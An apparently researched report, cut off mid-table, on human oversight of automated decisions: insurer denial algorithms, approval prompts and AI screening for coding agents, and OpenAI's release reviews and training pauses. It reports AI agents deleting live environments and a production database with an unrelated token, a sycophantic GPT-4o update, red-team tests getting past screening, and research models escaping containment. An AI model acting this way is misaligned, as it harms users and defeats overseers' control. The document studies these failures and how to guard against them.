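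Part of such a sample may be available. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of the proposed class, and that the plaintiffs never responded. The offer was meant to identify staff, and the class includes only people who lost benefits, but independent physicians could still use those records to estimate how many of the denials were wrong.

### What regulators require

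The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued new rules for Medicare Advantage in April 2023. Since January 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and judge medical need by each patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical need. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient and establish that the patient no longer qualifies.

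naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorisation in May 2023, a month after the new rules and two months after STAT's first article. The timing suggests a response to one or the other, but it could be a coincidence.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and has barred AI tools from basing their conclusions solely on data about groups of people. The law probably wouldn't help patients like Lokken even if they lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

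Federal policy has been less consistent. In April 2025, CMS left a proposed provision on AI out of its final Medicare Advantage rule. In January 2026, it began a six-state pilot in which private companies use AI to help review certain requests under traditional Medicare. Only clinicians may deny a request, but the companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, which gives them a reason to prefer denials.

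The Senate report recommended more direct measures, including, according to AJMC, audits after sharp rises in denials and rules to limit the influence of predictive tools on human decisions. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes how the two senators later wrote to the same three insurers to request records, after a federal inspector general issued new reports on denials of post-acute care.

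CMS's rules specify who must decide and what they must consider, but an insurer could formally meet both requirements and still give case managers a 1% target.

### How a target can take away authority

The EU's AI Act would require a company like naviHealth to give its overseers authority, which the coordinators already have on paper. They can approve more days without asking a physician, and UnitedHealth says they set review dates using their own clinical judgement.

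A target discourages coordinators from using that authority. An extra week of care counts against a coordinator's figures, but when a patient goes home a week too early, the patient suffers the consequences and the figures may even improve. Workload adds to the pressure, because a coordinator who is behind on paperwork has little time to argue with a medical director. Dismissing one coordinator is enough to warn a whole team, and if the most independent coordinators leave, the rest will agree with the tool more often.

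The target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff have to end stays close to the estimated date, actual stays will match the estimates even when the estimates are medically wrong.

There is a reasonable case for some kind of target, since long stays cost money and can delay a patient's return to normal life, and coordinators may differ for no good medical reason. UnitedHealth notes that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. But closeness to the tool's estimate measures only how closely coordinators followed it. naviHealth could instead deal with unexplained differences by comparing how patients fare after discharge, including how many return to hospital.

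When such a system fails, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest, even if they barely controlled it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on pilots who had struggled to understand what the aircraft's automation was doing.

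The idea fits naviHealth only partly. If the plaintiffs are right, medical directors signed denials that the system had largely determined. UnitedHealth argues that physicians made those decisions, and if that defence succeeds, any wrongful denial will look like a physician's mistake, which would make the physicians a moral crumple zone. So far, though, most of the blame has fallen on the company and its algorithm, and the lawsuit names three companies but no individual physicians. By Lynch's account, naviHealth punished her partly for departing from the system, not for its failures, so she isn't an example either. Management also imposed the limits on staff. A medical director has a file to read and could refuse to sign if the employer allowed it, unlike a pilot who may have only seconds to understand a machine.

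### What an auditor would ask for

UnitedHealth agreed to show the plaintiffs how it evaluates medical directors and that their pay doesn't depend on how many requests they deny. It objected to doing the same for coordinators, arguing that they can't deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The company must hand over records on how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined both groups since November 2017. It must also produce documents on nH Predict's purpose and its review by the company's AI Review Board, but not the tool's data or source code.

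That is close to what an auditor would need, but an auditor should also ask for records of individual cases:

- The estimate, the review dates and the actual length of every stay. From these, the auditor can calculate how often each coordinator goes beyond the estimate, and how often each medical director agrees when a coordinator asks for more time.
- What happened to the staff who went beyond it most often, including those who have left. Personnel files won't be enough, because UnitedHealth says they generally record a dismissal only with a code such as "involuntary" and leave out managers' notes.
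- How many cases each medical director decides on a busy day, and how long each file stays open.
- How patients fared after discharge, especially those whose coverage ended on the estimated date.
- Whether the AI Review Board could change a staff target or only the software.
- A random sample of denials for independent physicians to judge.

The auditor could also study the effects of two changes naviHealth has already made. If stays moved closer to the estimates after the target narrowed from 3% to 1%, while the tool and the mix of patients stayed the same, the target probably influenced decisions. If medical directors approved more referrals after May 2023, when they stopped receiving nH Predict reports with requests for a place, the reports may have been influencing them. The second comparison should end in December 2023, before CMS's new rules took effect. Even then, approvals may have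 risen because STAT's articles had made everyone more careful.

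## Approval prompts and permissions for AI coding agents

A software developer who supervises an AI coding agent may face dozens of decisions in an hour, often about commands that take less than a second to run, while a care coordinator at naviHealth has days to decide whether a patient should stay longer. Developers can usually refuse an action without fear for their jobs, but they have little time to work out whether they should.

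A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells one called Claude Code. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* explains that Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer, create folders, delete files and send changes to GitHub, where teams keep shared code.

### How a coding agent works

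Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent why some customers pay for shipping twice. The agent's language model receives the request and a list of tools, and picks one, such as a search for "shipping" in the shop's code. The software around the model runs the search and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. It might open four files, change two lines, run the shop's tests and, when one fails, change a third line. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and a small repair could easily take thirty.

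Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's several permission modes. In manual mode, the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer sees the proposed command or edit and can approve it, refuse it or, in many cases, tell the agent not to ask about that kind of action again.

An approval prompt shows what the agent is about to do, but not necessarily what will happen as a result. If the agent proposes to delete a folder called "old_orders", the one-line command is easy to read, but whether it is safe depends on whether the folder contains leftover test data or the only copy of last year's orders. The developer has to leave the prompt and open the folder to find out. The developer can stop the deletion with one keystroke, and so has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but not much epistemic access.

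Checking 200 prompts at 15 seconds each also takes 50 minutes of a working day. At three seconds each, it takes ten minutes, but three seconds is only enough time to recognise a familiar command, not to look inside a folder.

The volume of agent work is a problem even for the company that makes the agent. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

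Unlike an approval, a permission settles in advance what the agent can do, so it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the time. For example, a shop could give the agent an account that can read the orders database but not delete anything. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even if the developer has turned off the prompts. Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach.

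### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

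Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching for trouble (on the loop). That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely overall. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting. A fair comparison would count interruptions and refusals together, and would separate users who stop a dangerous deletion from those who interrupt to add an instruction.

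The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long without starting on something else.

Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. About 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls sampled (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because a Claude model classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see what checks its customers made later.

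### Why Anthropic changed the default

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This could be because users approve prompts carelessly or because nearly all the commands were safe. Other figures in the announcement make carelessness a more likely explanation. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

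Users were much more critical of the plans Claude Code can present before it changes anything, rejecting 39% of them. A plan for the shipping repair gives the developer one decision about something they understand, instead of thirty prompts about parts of the same job. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% isn't a count of errors caught.

To test the prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic screening, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks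 those that look harmful.

Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the screening blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Screening blocked it | Screening allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows what a human reviewer would add to the screening. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the screening allowed, or about 5%. A company that kept both checks and changed nothing else would gain very little from the human review.

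Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to real work. Testers had no stake in the test environment, and a developer whose customers depend on a database might read more carefully. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screen that blocked every command would score 100% despite being useless. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the screening works without slowing people down. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

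Data from actual use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked only at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the screened ones. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Those who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group, which could explain some of the gap regardless of how well each method worked.

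Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. It reports that business customers who use the screening submit about 25% more code changes. It also chose to compare the screening with how a typical user clicks through frequent prompts. It did not test a developer who sees five prompts a day, all about serious actions. The evidence is good enough to conclude that people were bad at the task the old prompts gave them, but not that automatic screening is better than well-designed human review.

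Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the screening with synthetic examples designed to get past it. The share the screening missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor how well it oversees the agents on its own systems. Giving evaluators similar access to the data on customers' agents would make the August comparison easier to trust.

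The screening began in March 2026 as an option that an administrator had to approve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. It is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. When the screening blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user.

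Anthropic warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. For example, suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one of them is dangerous. If the screening performs as it did in the experiment, a dangerous action gets through about once every nine days. With reviewers like the testers, one gets through on about six days in seven. The screening is much better, but even one failure every nine days is unacceptable if it could mean losing the customer database, so the company also needs limits on what its agents can reach.

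The change of default moves many people from one form of oversight to another without each of them choosing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability. Setting a default is one way they make that choice.

### How developers supervise agents

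Usage data can show how often people click "approve", but not what they were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents daily. They described four kinds of oversight work:

| Kind of work | What developers did | What made it difficult |
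|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Agents sometimes ignored instructions, and some developers never changed the default settings |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at the logs and noticed when a run took unusually long | They rarely did it, and redirecting an agent halfway often failed |
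| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and each correction meant reading it again |

Half the work of overseeing a coding agent happens before the agent starts, and approval logs don't record it. A developer who spends 20 minutes dividing a job into five small tasks may prevent more mistakes than one who dutifully approves 200 commands.

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards got the most attention in the interviews, and developers had found four ways to shorten it. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Many relied on tests, assuming that code that passed was correct. Developers also skimmed the changes for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing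 every line and deciding it "looked legit".

These shortcuts save a lot of time. Running tests is standard practice and gives the developer evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description. But tests cover only the situations someone thought of. If the shop has no test for customers with two delivery addresses, the agent could fix the shipping charge for everyone else and double it for them. If the agent wrote the tests too, both the code and the tests could contain the same misunderstanding. Skimming is weaker than testing because code can look fine and still be wrong.

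Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field is the riskiest shortcut because the developer is least able to spot errors there. One interviewee gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This comparison would catch an error that only one of them makes, but both may have learned the same outdated advice.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, which sells coding agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues say this was because developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work, and that the five who worked elsewhere described similar experiences. The interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents. The interviews are a good source of ideas about what supervision involves, but we can't tell from them how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through.

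Even a careful reader would miss some of an agent's influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to work through a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. For each choice, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

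Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The direct effect on the final recommendation was also small enough to be due to chance. But a company that employs analysts for their judgement would presumably want to know that a random choice could replace so much of it. An approval prompt wouldn't reveal this, because every command the agent ran was legitimate.

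### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. This leaves the operator badly prepared for the rare and difficult situations in which the machine fails and a person has to take over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent's user wants the task finished but must at once judge each action, keep track of a long plan and foresee side effects. Nobody can do all this at the agent's speed, so people start approving actions out of habit. Users also write less code themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to recognise a bad change.

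Mitchell and colleagues end their argument with a possible feedback loop in training, which they don't measure. AI companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents whose plans are easy to approve, with confident summaries and few awkward details. Reviewers would then pay even less attention.

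The argument combines two effects that need different remedies. Fatigue sets in within hours, and a night's sleep fixes much of it. The testers' falling refusal rate is at least consistent with this effect. Loss of skill takes longer and is harder to reverse, but the evidence for it is weaker, as the mixed results on doctors who used AI for colonoscopy showed. The interviews offer some indirect support, since one developer spent a surprisingly long time on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code. But that shows unfamiliarity with one program, not a general decline in ability. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two papers aren't entirely independent.

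Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings. For a team that uses coding agents, they could look like this:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The developer writes down how they would solve the problem before seeing the agent's plan |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents related changes together, and only serious actions need separate approval |
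| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants errors and checks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Developers regularly do some of their work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't gain from a quick approval and has no target for the volume of code |

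Some of these measures conflict in practice. Adding friction at every step would worsen the fatigue that breaks are supposed to relieve, so it makes sense only after the team has cut the number of decisions. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers use review times to judge performance, developers will learn to inflate them by leaving the window open while they are away.

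One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. This is only partly convincing, because experienced Claude Code users do behave differently from beginners, which is a kind of adaptation. But nobody has shown whether the new habits help users catch dangerous actions more often than the old ones did.

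### Approving each step or being able to intervene

In its February study, Anthropic argued that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require people to approve every action. It advised governments not to mandate step-by-step approval, which would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is compatible with that advice, since it generally requires that overseers be able to override and stop a system, not that they approve each action.

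The August experiment supports Anthropic's view that approvals are weak, but it doesn't support the idea that people intervene well, because another AI system outperformed the testers, not a person watching from a distance. People have to notice a problem before they can intervene, and most of the developers interviewed never actively followed their agents' reasoning. Some who did intervene couldn't correct the agent and had to stop it and start again.

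An agent can also help by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This helps when a request is ambiguous, but not when the model is confident and wrong. The screened mode loses some of this benefit because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking.

Anthropic disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues less than it seems to. Both want people to make fewer and more meaningful decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues' list includes limits on what an agent may do without approval. They differ mainly over whether a person who makes few decisions will stay alert enough to make them well. This probably matters less if the agent's actions are reversible, because a developer who finds a bad edit an hour later can restore the old file, but can't undo a permanent deletion.

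### Amazon's Kiro incident

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Employees told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The change did not require a second person's approval, as it normally would have.

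Amazon blamed user error rather than AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the incident affected one cost-management service in part of China, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that it had since introduced compulsory peer review for access to production systems.

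The two accounts are mostly compatible. An agent can choose a drastic solution, and excess permissions can let it carry it out. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer who knew that customers were using the system would probably have looked for a smaller repair first and taken longer over it. Calling the incident user error also holds the engineer responsible for permissions that somebody else may have set, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

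It isn't clear whether the engineer saw a prompt that described the deletion. If they did and approved it, another prompt of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business, after several outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed the coverage and said that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and none had involved code written by AI, so the report is poor evidence of what Amazon requires.

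Other companies may be tempted to have a senior engineer review every AI-assisted change. A senior engineer knows more about what could go wrong and isn't the person who wants the task finished. But if eight engineers each submitted five such changes a day, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take six hours and forty minutes, and the senior engineer would soon be skimming like everyone else. A rule that covered only changes to live systems might leave three or four a day, few enough to review properly. It should also cover changes made by hand, since a deletion does the same damage whether a person or an AI agent makes it.

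### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was running in the coding tool Cursor with a Claude model, doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

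To delete the volume, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for software, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, so one command removed both. The whole incident took about nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

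Even someone watching could not have intervened in nine seconds. They would have had to understand from a technical identifier that the volume belonged to the live system, remember that the backups were in the same place, and reach the stop button. In a case like this, an on-the-loop overseer can help only if something slows the action down.

### Which control would have worked

| Control | Kiro | PocketOS |
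|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Would probably have prevented it, by Amazon's own account | Would have prevented it, because a token limited to web addresses can't delete data |
| A second approver | Might have prevented it, if the approver realised the system was live | Would have helped only if the hosting company enforced it |
| Protected backups | Wouldn't have prevented it, but might have shortened the interruption | Wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but would have made recovery much easier |
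| Better instructions to the agent | Unreliable | Unreliable, since the agent already had instructions against destructive actions |
| A clearer approval prompt | Might have helped, if the engineer read it | Might have helped, if it had named the live database and its backups |

Narrower permissions work best in both cases, mainly because they still work when everyone is tired or in a hurry. They also work whatever caused the bad command, whether the agent misunderstood the task, followed hidden instructions in a file or guessed. But developers need broad access during emergencies, and having to request permission for every unusual repair will slow them down when speed matters most. Temporary access is a reasonable compromise. An engineer could get the right to change a live system for one hour, while the agent keeps its narrower account unless the engineer deliberately extends the access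 to it.

Permissions are also easy to get wrong. PocketOS presumably thought its token was only for web addresses, but it allowed more, and Amazon said its engineer's access was broader than expected. A company can check its permissions by trying to delete a harmless test database with each of its agent's accounts. If the deletion succeeds, the account has too much access.

A second approver is most useful when the first can't see all of a change's effects, such as those on another team's customers. But the system that carries out the deletion has to enforce the approval. At PocketOS, a company rule requiring two people to agree would have made no difference, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway. A very small company may also have only one person awake, and then a delay can partly replace the second approver. If Railway had kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing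 them, the founder would have had two days to intervene instead of nine seconds.

Backups belong in a separate account that the agent can't reach. They let the company recover from a data loss that could otherwise end the business, although they don't keep the service running, and restoring yesterday's copy still loses today's bookings. The company should also rehearse restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

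Better instructions are the easiest control to add, but also the weakest. They probably reduce dangerous attempts, and the developers in the interviews thought standing instructions improved their agents' work. But an instruction not to delete anything important works only if the model correctly identifies what is important, and at PocketOS the agent was apparently trying to repair a test system. The approval gate in Copilot Cowork has a similar limit, because it protects users only if they understand what they are approving. For an action as serious as deleting a volume, the prompt could state in plain words which customers use the volume, when its data last changed and whether a separate backup exists. The developer would then read one sentence instead of investigating an identifier, and would see such a prompt perhaps once a month.

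## OpenAI's release reviews, a withdrawn update and training pauses

Customers of an AI laboratory can limit what its agents may delete, but the laboratory decides whether to release a model, withdraw it or stop training it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done all of these since April 2025, and has published enough to show where its staff's judgement affected the outcome and where it didn't.

### An update that flattered its users

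On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of sound answers. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

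OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covers | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Results were generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
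| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No release test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | A small group of users gets the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The testers' unease led OpenAI to consider holding the update back, but it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

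The company then watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so users had no particular reason to look out for odd behaviour.

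### Why the testers lost

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, gets a score for each and gradually shifts towards answers that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

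OpenAI then judged the finished model in an A/B test, partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training and testing therefore both partly rewarded user approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the test whether or not it deserved that approval. The GPT-4o update is a real chatbot example of something like the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear in agents.

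The ratings also came too early. Someone who asks whether to quit a steady job and sell candles may be delighted to read that the plan is brave, then learn three months later that it was a bad one. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Averages can also hide harm. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations and the share with a thumbs-up rises from 60% to 62%, a gain of 200. The answers could still have become worse in ten conversations with people in a mental health crisis.

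The testers' doubts also did not formally count in the launch decision. OpenAI's main safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company used its measures of problems such as deception mostly to track progress. The testers had some of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, since they noticed that something was wrong, but they had little causal power.

In fairness to OpenAI, the testers' evidence was thin. None of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to know how often a tester's unease predicted real trouble. If testers feel uneasy about every second update, cancelling all of those updates will waste a lot of good work. But instead of launching or cancelling, OpenAI could have delayed the release for a week, asked the testers for examples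 of what felt off and written a test based on them. It already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made their work part of the release process.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, announce even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison was much happier with this explanation than with OpenAI's first, which he had found "relatively thin".

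These are the right changes, but the promise doesn't specify how strong a doubt has to be to delay a launch, or who must approve a model's behaviour. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would follow the testers' advice today. OpenAI could help by publishing how many launches it has delayed mainly because of that advice.

### From research to release

In April 2025, OpenAI was mostly concerned with what a model might do once the public had it. Newer models can do damage earlier, because staff use them as agents inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, therefore covers the whole path from training to release. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains, a model has to pass a safety review before each move to a new stage, and the review examines both the model and its safeguards:

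| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Public release | With many more users, tasks and settings | The same tests and filters, outside testing of the most capable models, and investigation of misuse |

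The review before staff use is probably the most valuable addition. A model that can edit OpenAI's source code could harm the company, and perhaps its customers, before anyone outside knows it exists. One of the tests replays past jobs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model would handle them. OpenAI also monitors the model while staff use it, and looks back at the alerts in the next review, before public release.

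OpenAI's decision-makers are easier to identify than those at Microsoft, which doesn't explain who can block a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for the most serious risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may also review decisions at each of the three stages.

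So the advisory group can't block a release if the leadership rejects its advice. The board might be able to, and its directors have an unusual legal duty. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions when they let OpenAI restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One is that directors may consider only the company's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. This makes it harder for a director to justify an unsafe launch by pointing to a competitor. But the company's own rules let it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports.

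Reviewers also need specific claims to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. Other safety-critical industries already use them. A simple safety case for a training run might contain three claims: that the model can't reach the internet, that staff would find out if it did, and that they could stop it before it caused harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a sceptical colleague can challenge them one at a time, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the run is safe.

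OpenAI thinks structured safety documents should be required before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

### Thirty-five seconds

On 20 September 2026, eight days before OpenAI published that proposal, a research model in training reached the public internet. Its environment should have prevented this, but OpenAI's network restrictions had a gap. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet."

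The safety case also relied on monitoring to detect a breach, which it did. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the September alert was in that category, the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

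By November, OpenAI had a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Researchers write their own programs to run these jobs, and some may forget to include a stop function, but the Control Room can still stop the output because it cuts off the model itself. If the Control Room breaks down, the output of the most advanced models stops too. This is good design, because a breakdown then causes a delay instead of leaving a model running that nobody can stop.

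However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September nearly all the delay came before that, so a faster halt would have saved very little. OpenAI's monitoring should now stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, but an automatic stop failed in September. The company could test the whole process with unannounced drills, much as the EDPS suggests for planted errors, and publish the time from the first alert to the last output, which would be more useful to outsiders than the 35-second figure.

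Agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and that many agents together do about 97 hours of work in that time. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. A halt system can limit a long incident, but isolation has to prevent the fast ones. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour in the research stage.

### Three interruptions in one summer

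OpenAI stopped some of its work three times between July and October 2026:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Models had broken out of an internal test |
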